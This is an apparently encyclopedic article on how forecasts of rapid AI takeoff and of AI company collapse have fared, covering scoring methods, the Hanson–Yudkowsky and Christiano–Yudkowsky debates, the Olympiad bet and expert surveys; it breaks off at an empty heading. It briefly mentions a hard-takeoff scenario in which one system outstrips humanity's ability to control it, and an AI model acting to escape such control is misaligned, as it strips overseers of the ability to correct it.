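# How predictions of rapid AI takeoff and of the collapse of leading AI companies have fared

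## What was predicted, and how such predictions can be scored

Forecasts of sudden change in artificial intelligence (AI) concern either the technology or the companies developing it. In the older forecasts, about the technology, AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own development, so that capabilities that would otherwise take years arrive within months. In the newer ones, which have become more common since 2023, a leading developer runs out of money or is absorbed by a larger firm. That developer is most often OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

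Both kinds of prediction include a well-known example with a 2027 deadline. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, puts superhuman coding, superhuman AI research and superintelligence within months of one another in that year. In a January New York Times essay, *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, Mallaby (2026) bet that OpenAI's money would be gone within 18 months, by mid-July 2027. As of 4 December 2026, neither deadline had passed.

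The two kinds of prediction are logically independent. AI can advance rapidly while the company that made it famous fails, and a company can prosper for decades selling AI that never takes off. Mallaby holds the first of these views. He thinks the promise of AI is real and that OpenAI's failure "wouldn't be an indictment of A.I." The economics blogger Noah Smith raised the same possibility two weeks later in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith 2026). In practice the two may still affect each other. The collapse of a large lab could frighten investors away from the whole sector and slow research everywhere, while a lab that automated its own research might earn enough to recover from financial trouble. Even so, neither a bankruptcy nor a rising valuation would show whether a forecast of rapid takeoff was right.

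### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and discontinuity

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or more. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen competing definitions. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the clock time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more capable than all of humanity together. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow by the first definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

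Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measured takeoff speed by economic growth rather than elapsed time. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. A takeoff can be slow by this test but fast by Bostrom's. This would happen if ordinary, sub-human AI had already doubled world output in four years and a lab's system then went from human level to superintelligence in three days.

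One of the best-known disputes was about how uneven progress would be between projects, rather than how fast it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with "hard" takeoff, expected a single system to outstrip the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that progress would not be so uneven, but he also argued that AI could make the economy double in months, so it would be wrong to classify his prediction as "slow".

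An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI systems, with each gain speeding up the next. Recent papers define it in two ways. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its result, the compression of years of advances into months or less. They judged in September 2026 that productivity gains from automated research had not reached the threshold needed to trigger one, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defined it by its mechanism, a feedback loop strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. A loop could meet the second definition and still take years to produce anything that meets the first. According to the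 October paper, researchers also have no commonly agreed measure of how far AI research is automated, so there is no obvious standard for scoring forecasts of either event.

A discontinuity is a single advance well above the previous trend, measured by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. For example, the research group AI Impacts notes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress. AI Impacts also points out that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, since a smooth curve can still be very steep. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a roughly 15% chance of a takeoff in under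 a year even if progress stays continuous. That estimate is about what AI could do. How quickly AI changes any particular industry also depends on deployment decisions and bottlenecks, so a takeoff in capability might show up late, or only faintly, in economic statistics.

### Grades of company trouble

Words such as "fail", "collapse" and "go bust" cover outcomes that differ greatly for staff, creditors and customers. The most severe is liquidation, in which the company closes and its creditors divide what is left. In a distressed sale, the company sells itself because it can no longer fund its operations. In an absorption, a larger company takes a lab's staff or technology, with or without buying the company. The mildest outcome is that rivals overtake a lab that remains solvent. Here, "lab failure" means any of the first three outcomes, which end a leading AI company as an independent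 developer, but not the loss of its lead.

A claim can change grade as people repeat it. Mallaby predicted that OpenAI would run out of money and thought a cash-rich company would probably absorb it. Two days later, MacDailyNews ran the headline *Sam Altman’s OpenAI could go bankrupt in the next 18 months* (2026). Bankruptcy is a legal proceeding that a takeover might well avoid, and American law also allows a bankrupt company to reorganise and carry on. The technology analyst Benedict Evans made a claim of the mildest grade when he wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that OpenAI's business lacks a clear competitive lead, so it would be unfair to score him as having predicted collapse.

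The table sets five outcomes against four wordings of the prediction.

| What happens | "It will go bankrupt" | "It will run out of money" | Lab failure | "It will lose its lead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Distressed sale | Wrong, unless the sale goes through a bankruptcy court | Right | Right | Not settled |
| Absorption of a lab that still has cash | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not settled |
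| Emergency funding on harsh terms; the lab stays independent | Wrong | Open to dispute | Wrong | Not settled |
| Rivals overtake a solvent lab | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The fourth row is likely to cause the most argument, which only wording fixed in advance can settle. A company that was rescued just before it ran out of money did not literally run out, but someone who predicted that it would can fairly say they diagnosed the problem correctly.

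### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be fully scored when it names an event that outsiders can check, a deadline and a probability. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observe that most earlier AI forecasts did not name such an event, because they were about machine intelligence in general, for which no metric exists. They contrast these with a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the chess ratings of the best programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that the human champion would be defeated in 1997. Takeoff forecasts are more often vague, and AI Impacts calls the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous".

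A careful reader can sometimes turn a vague claim into a testable one. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) treat any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and try to extract one when the original wording is unclear. Their example is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where the reader has to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. The extracted claim is usually weaker than the original sounded. The reader can also cheat by choosing an extreme version of an opponent's claim and a modest version of a friend's.

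The statistician I. J. Good supplied all three elements in 1965, which was rare for the period. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. Nobody had built one by the end of 2000, so the forecast was wrong. Good also predicted that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. That forecast applies only once the machine exists, so it has not yet been tested.

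Some wrong forecasts turn out to have been early. The State of AI Report, an annual review that closes with about ten predictions for the coming year, predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report marked this a miss a year later, but it later came true. The report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. That deserves some credit, but anyone who has just missed a deadline can claim to be early, so a forecast should be called early only after the event has happened. Until then, it is wrong. Making a new forecast doesn't extend the old deadline either. In a later interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, Mallaby saw "a real chance" that OpenAI would run out of money within the next 18 months, which is a second, softer forecast with its own date.

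An open forecast is one whose deadline has not passed. Nobody can mark it right or wrong yet, but the time already elapsed is evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a collapse within two years and thinks the risk is evenly spread. If the first year passes without a collapse, the 30 points assigned to that year are ruled out. That leaves 30 points for a collapse in the second year and 40 for survival, so the forecast should drop to 30/70, or about 43%. A forecaster who still says 60% has either learned something new or failed to update. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle first, and the experts put methods for checking partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities.

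Many takeoff forecasts are conditional as well as open. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* project, estimated when superhuman coding would arrive. It assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. If one of those assumptions fails, the forecast no longer applies and cannot be scored as right or wrong. The conditions therefore need to be as checkable as the event, and these are not entirely checkable. For instance, it is unclear whether a pause of a few weeks at one company would count as a self-imposed slowdown.

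The choice of grader also matters. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the predictions did surprisingly well. Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, but it keeps their original wording and publishes a reason for every verdict, so a sceptic can regrade them.

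### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the mean, and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Good's "more probable than not", read as a little over 50%, scores a little over 0.25. Because the rule squares the error, confident mistakes raise the score far more than hesitant ones, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

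Suppose two people estimate, at the start of each of five years, the probability that a certain company will collapse that year. One says 80% every time and the other says 5%. The company survives four years and collapses in the fifth.

| | Outcome | Score at 80% | Score at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of years 1 to 4 | No collapse | 0.64 | 0.0025 |
| Year 5 | Collapse | 0.04 | 0.9025 |
| Mean over five years | | 0.52 | 0.18 |

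The pessimist is right in year five but scores about twice as badly as a coin-flipper overall, because of the four confident false alarms before that. Newspapers that year would probably still credit the pessimist with foreseeing the event.

The second forecaster's good average score shows little skill. She gave a 5% chance of collapse every year, including the year it happened, so anyone who relied on her got no warning. Her average was good because nothing happened in the other four years. The State of AI Report notes that in its own field, a forecaster who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would score well but provide no useful information. The Brier score also treats a missed collapse and a false alarm of equal size as equally bad, though a creditor or a large customer might consider one worse than the other.

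The ranking also depends on the question. If each annual figure is the chance of collapse for a company that has survived so far, the pessimist's numbers imply a 99.97% chance of collapse at some point in the five years, and the optimist's imply 23%. On that five-year question the pessimist does better, scoring almost 0 to the optimist's 0.60. The pessimist was right that the company would collapse but had no idea when. Her forecast may be enough for someone signing a five-year contract, but someone who used it to bet on the date would lose badly. Fixing the question before the outcome is known prevents either forecaster from later choosing the version that gives her the better score.

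Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 10%, the event should happen about one time in ten. In the example, the collapse happened in one year out of five, which matches neither 80% nor 5%. Five years is a short series, but it is much stronger evidence against the pessimist's 80% than against the 5%. The company would have had a 0.16% chance of surviving the first four years if 80% had been correct, whereas a collapse within the five years would have had a 23% chance if 5% had been correct.

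Neither measure works on forecasts without probabilities. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, counting partial hits as misses. This rate is impressive if most of the events were unlikely beforehand, as the report says, but ordinary if they were about as likely as not.

### Selection effects

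The forecasts people remember are a poor sample of the forecasts people made. Bold claims spread further than cautious ones and often become bolder in the retelling, as the bankruptcy headline did. Luck also affects which forecasters get credit. If twenty commentators each pick one of five years at random for a collapse that does come in one of those years, about four will name the right year, and few readers will look up the other sixteen.

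Vague predictions are rarely recorded as errors. Someone who says that AI is about to change everything, or that the bubble cannot last, can claim success under many outcomes and will rarely have to concede failure. The State of AI Report asserts that most year-ahead commentary on AI is never checked. This claim favours the report, which scores its own past predictions, but few rival publications seem to do the same. Any tally of scorable forecasts therefore leans towards people who were willing to make specific predictions, and they may well be better forecasters than the rest.

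Predictions of rare events are also hard to score because there are so few cases to check them against. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, searched the history of technology and found ten events that each robustly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in a single step. The record of leading AI companies provides even less evidence. Suppose that six of them had operated for four years without a failure, giving 24 company-years. If the companies' fates are independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 29% if the true failure rate were 5% a year, and 8% if it were 10%. The record would favour the lower rate by less than four to one, which is too little to settle an argument between people who started with very different estimates.

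## Individual predictions and bets about a rapid takeoff

The oldest dated forecasts of a takeoff include both a date by which someone will have built a machine more capable than people and a claim that progress will be extremely fast after that. Several of the dates have passed without such a machine, so the claim about speed remains untested.

### The early dates

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century is the best known of the failures. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines than people could. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In a 1970 paper, he forecast one for the early 1990s, which was also wrong.

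The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence starts to set the pace of events. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Knowing that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

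The thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023. That prediction looks wrong, although a defender could say that "means" covers hardware nobody yet knew how to use. The window is easier to judge. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, as Vinge expected, and on 4 December 2026 the window still had four years left. He gave no probability, and AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, alongside computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. He also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. It didn't, at least for the chips that train AI. Vinge thought the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterwards.

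Yudkowsky's early dates are harder to score because he presented them as goals. In the early 2000s, after co-founding the Singularity Institute, he wrote that he had a "target date", not a projection. He wanted the singularity to happen in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving that through AI if given $100 million a year. The institute itself hoped to finish in 2008 or so. Nobody gave him the money, so his conditional forecast was never tested, but he now looks far too optimistic about how small and quick a project would be enough. He has since disavowed many of his writings from those years.

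Yudkowsky was more plainly wrong about nanotechnology, which he believed in his late teens and early twenties was likely to kill everyone within a decade, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel recounted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, though he admitted that he had picked his examples selectively. After some criticism, he narrowed his complaint about takeoff to say that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a fast one, because the published arguments still had large gaps. One commenter answered that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but, as Garfinkel replied, it isn't much of a reason to adopt his probabilities.

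Kurzweil has been more consistent. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He puts the singularity at 2045. Both forecasts are still open. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used the 2029 forecast as an example of a claim that can be scored as stated. That seems generous, because the result depends heavily on who the judges are and how long they have. When Kurzweil bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor in 2002, they had to write detailed rules.

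Kurzweil's supporters often cite his earlier record, which he graded himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives his totals for 108 predictions from his 1999 book: 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", and six in the lower grades. Another popular figure is 86%, which Luu's *Futurist predictions* traces to a count of 147 predictions, with 115 correct and another 12 off by a year or two. Without those 12, it falls to 78%. Outside graders, including the volunteers who checked the 1999 book, have given him lower marks than he gave himself. Many of these predictions were also about ordinary computing, and someone can foresee the spread of the internet and still be wrong about what happens after human-level AI.

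### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the most famous argument about takeoff in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a small project might find a few deep insights, build an AI able to improve its own design and pull ahead of everyone else before they could catch up. His favourite precedent was human evolution, because humans build cities and rockets with brains not very different from those of other apes.

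Hanson thought that useful innovations are mostly small and numerous. Inventors copy, buy and steal one another's ideas, so a lead in one place rarely grows for long. He also thought that a capable mind needs a large stock of accumulated knowledge, which no small team could write or gather alone. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster, but many people shared in the growth. He expected the same of the next acceleration, even if it was very fast by present standards.

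They disagreed about how much a single insight can be worth, how quickly rivals can copy it, and how much knowledge an AI needs before it is useful. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has partly supported each of them. It favours Yudkowsky on the first and third points, because a few general methods have replaced many hand-built components and systems acquire most of their knowledge in training. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* notes that the transformer, a network design developed for language, later matched or beat the leading specialised networks at classifying images. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go without human games to copy.

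Hanson's predictions about copying and about who can afford to compete have held up better than Yudkowsky's. Microsoft described its 2023 commitment to OpenAI as a multibillion-dollar investment, so OpenAI is not a small project. Leads have also been short. In late 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and within three months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported doing so. Hanson also expected detailed simulations of human brains to come before other human-level AI, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2008. The central event in Yudkowsky's account, an AI that improves itself faster than anyone else can follow, could still happen at a large company.

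In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" when their debate is compared with later history. He argued that the Go programs had surprised people with Hanson's gradualist outlook, and that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards and deny that they were surprised. He also praised Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for predicting that networks would keep improving as they grew larger. Amodei was right, but the example supports the view that progress comes from spending at least as well as the view that it comes from insight.

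One critic answered that such claims have far too many degrees of freedom to count as a forecasting record, and asked for proper probability scores instead. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that the same people had accepted Garfinkel's examples, which were no more rigorous. Both complaints seem fair. In 2008, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky wrote down probabilities for enough near-term events, and nobody can reconstruct them now.

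Christiano answered that if some measure of progress had been smooth all along and people had merely failed to notice which one, they should be able to list plausible measures in advance. A gradualist should give each measure a higher chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would, and the two could bet on the difference.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021

The two men had difficulty finding such bets, because Yudkowsky expected "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", whereas Christiano expected smooth growth to continue and become overwhelming. Both were willing to extend current trends over the next few years, so events in ordinary years could not settle their disagreement.

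Christiano's main argument was that when investors can see that a technology will be valuable, they pay for crude early versions, which earn some money before the mature one exists. He would not be very surprised if an industry spending $1 billion a year on research went from making no profit to making $1 billion a year. But he thought it implausible that a project would spend $1 billion and then take in $100 billion a year, let alone that one would spend $100 million and take over the world.

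The rise of humans is the standard counterexample, since no earlier ape achieved even a small fraction of what humans later did. Christiano thought the analogy was weak because evolution doesn't plan ahead. No investor saw the promise of early hominids and paid to speed up their development. But this answer works only if investors recognise a valuable technology in time, and Yudkowsky argues that they may not.

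Christiano listed several areas where he expected to forecast better: how often measurable trends break, where AI profits come from, how quickly spending grows, and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. He estimated that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Christiano kept asking about revenue, but Yudkowsky cared about what a system could suddenly do. Yudkowsky said that his view allowed for sudden jumps in the use of translation software, but that he had no strong opinion on whether anyone could charge much for it.

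Yudkowsky in turn named three events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) was ready to bet on fast growth but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case the winnings would be of little use to him.

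Christiano also assumed that he gave a much higher probability than Yudkowsky to a training run costing $1 billion. Such runs came later than the State of AI Report had predicted but within a few years of this exchange, and they fit Christiano's expectation of steadily rising investment. Yudkowsky never stated a number, so the runs can't count as a bet he lost. He had suggested that Christiano publish his picture of the next five years, much as Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, had done in a scenario that August.

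### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The one clear-cut disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under its time limits, in one of the years 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI capable of winning gold would exist by the end of 2025 at over 16%, and Christiano treated this as 16% when Yudkowsky didn't raise it. Participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament were also mostly sceptical of a gold medal.

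In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal results. A reader questioned whether they met the exact terms of the bet, but a public prediction market on the question resolved "yes" and Christiano accepted the result. The systems all failed problem 6, usually the hardest, so the medals didn't also count against his 4% forecast. A year later several systems scored a perfect 42, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026).

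Yudkowsky therefore did better, though not well. His Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Christiano had worked out the stakes beforehand in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he gave that a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% is not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano conceded that it might be sensible to make almost no adjustment.

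He gave good reasons for caution. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, investors had put little money into automated theorem proving, and the economic stakes were low. His arguments for a gradual takeoff apply to crowded and valuable industries, so a surprise in a neglected one is only limited evidence against them. Winning a school contest also doesn't show that an AI can speed up AI research, which a takeoff requires.

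But Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take it as evidence that engineering effort and social circumstances mattered more than the smooth scaling of machine learning. So he can't dismiss the result as irrelevant, and people who share his view shouldn't either. How much it should change their estimates depends partly on how the AI systems won the medal.

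One commenter on the bet, a former Olympiad silver medallist, had warned that a narrow program might win gold by brute force. The commenter argued that algebra software could handle most geometry problems, and that in a lucky year such as 2015 a specialised system might score 35 points without solving anything that needed real ingenuity. OpenAI's winning system, however, was a language model and "not a specific formal math system", according to a company statement reproduced on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The result was therefore more informative about general AI than a win by special-purpose software would have been. It also came from the most heavily funded line of research in the field, where Christiano's theory predicts steady progress.

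AI also didn't improve at math in much of a jump in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that in May a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad, and that older models seemed close to doing so. Christiano's 2022 forecast was badly wrong even though the last step before the medal was small. A steep but continuous trend would produce both, so the result is better evidence that AI was coming sooner than Christiano thought than that it will arrive in a single leap.

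### Is AI always twenty years away?

A larger sample can show whether people who predict AI share habits unrelated to evidence. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions, going back to 1950, that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

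Forecasters' dates often differed by fifty years. Among 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread. The paper concluded that expertise made no visible difference. This result was expected, because experts tend to do well when they repeat a task and get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none. The paper also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own life expectancy.

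Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction. In that column, "expert authority" meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that somebody else had relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and remarked that Grace had found the error only because the data were public.

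Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual fields. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
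| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers resemble futurists, perhaps because people who expect the technology soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Other AI researchers are much more cautious. Each group is small, and AI Impacts (2015), Grace's organisation, had to edit the original dataset before using it, partly to remove duplicates. Armstrong still found a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the miscellaneous one, but the share among ordinary AI researchers was 27%, a much weaker preference than the old saying suggests.

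The sample also over-represents people with something exciting to announce. The few well-known public predictions from before 1980 have nearly all expired. But a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and it suggests that most computer scientists of the time rightly did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

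"Twenty years" is a stock answer, which is a reason to distrust a forecast that gives it without an argument. The next such forecast could still be right, because if AI does arrive, a twenty-year prediction made twenty years earlier will have been correct. The paper's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more useful. People can estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but they are bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. If Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that a takeoff depends on a few insights, its date is especially hard for anyone, including him, to predict.

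### Running scorecards

Annual scorecards avoid some of these problems because their authors choose the questions in advance. The State of AI Report has the longest scorecard, with a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. Its 2025 predictions, the latest to be graded, were among its worst, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

The results also differ by subject. In an analysis of the forecasts made from 2018 to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct predictions, those about products and company behaviour scored 75% and those about research scored 63%. The four predictions about investment and the four about geopolitics each scored only 38%. The forecasts were often too specific about deals, such as mergers among chip companies that never closed. These scores don't directly test predictions of a rapid takeoff, because every forecast covers about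 a year of fairly ordinary events.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, her annual review on the forum LessWrong, Jessica Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. She marked one as correct, one as partly correct and the other ten as false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own, underestimated it. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who said that no single system would complete more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of the year. One of the failed predictions gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025.

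This was a convenience sample, and as Taylor says, people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. The sample shows that striking predictions for 2025 were too optimistic, but not that a careful forecaster would have been too optimistic.

Planned Obsolescence is a counterexample. In January 2026 its author chose pairs of tasks in five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. By 13 August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest Olympiad problem and settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. The author thought the last of these met the spirit of a 20% forecast about publishing in a top journal. But nobody had reported an AI planning a wedding from start to finish. Overall, the author judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than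 expected. AI models helped with the grading, and the author had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Still, AI had progressed faster in mathematics than two careful forecasters, Christiano and this author, had expected, but not in practical work that depends on judgement and reliability.

A few forecasts in Taylor's collection are about takeoff itself. The researcher known as Davidad guessed in 2025 that the "loop" in which AI improves its own algorithms would probably be closed by December 2026. That date has arrived, but he gave no test for a closed loop, so people can dispute whether he was right. Matthew Barnett, an economic forecaster, made a prediction that is easier to check. He did not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029, but he did expect *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around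 2029. If he is right, readers will learn very little from several years of impressive AI news about which side's forecasts are correct.

The heads of AI companies have made some of the most confident predictions. In 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor marked this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities complicate the verdict. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come by the end of 2026 "for sure". As of 4 December 2026, the second forecast has less than four weeks left. By his definition, it will be wrong if anyone still beats every AI at even one task.

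Amodei said in early 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". When the six months ended in September, Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are a poor measure of programming work. That objection to the measure is reasonable, but it somewhat changes the question. Amodei also hadn't made clear whether he meant his own company's code or everyone's. In a more demanding forecast the same year, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital interface a human worker can, and reason through tasks lasting days or weeks. The forecast was still open on 4 December 2026, and "early 2027" has no exact end date.

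## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and tournaments ask many people the same questions about what will happen by specific dates. A cautious, little-known researcher therefore counts as much as a famous one, and the organisers must set the wording before anyone knows the outcome. But few participants have a track record of forecasting AI, and changing a question's wording can shift the average answer by decades.

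### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times with nearly the same questions. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017), went to everyone who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), was expanded to cover six conferences and journals.

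The main question in every round is when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about feasibility, so a machine that nobody chooses to deploy would still count. A smaller group of respondents answers a question about "full automation of labour", which applies the same test to occupations instead of tasks.

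| Survey taken | Results published | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | January 2024 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To produce these dates, the survey team asks each respondent for three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may differ from the one a typical researcher would name. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 25%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that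 both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059, as first published, to 2060.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, when AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* still put HLMI 37 years away. The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the latest survey moved it another five years earlier. Researchers answered that survey in December 2024, so on 4 December 2026 their answers were two years old and did not reflect any later developments in AI.

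The 13-year move is odd given the answers to shorter-range questions. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as writing a hit song. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This suggests that few respondents had based their date for the remote, abstract event on their dates for the steps that might lead to it.

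### Milestones that have come due

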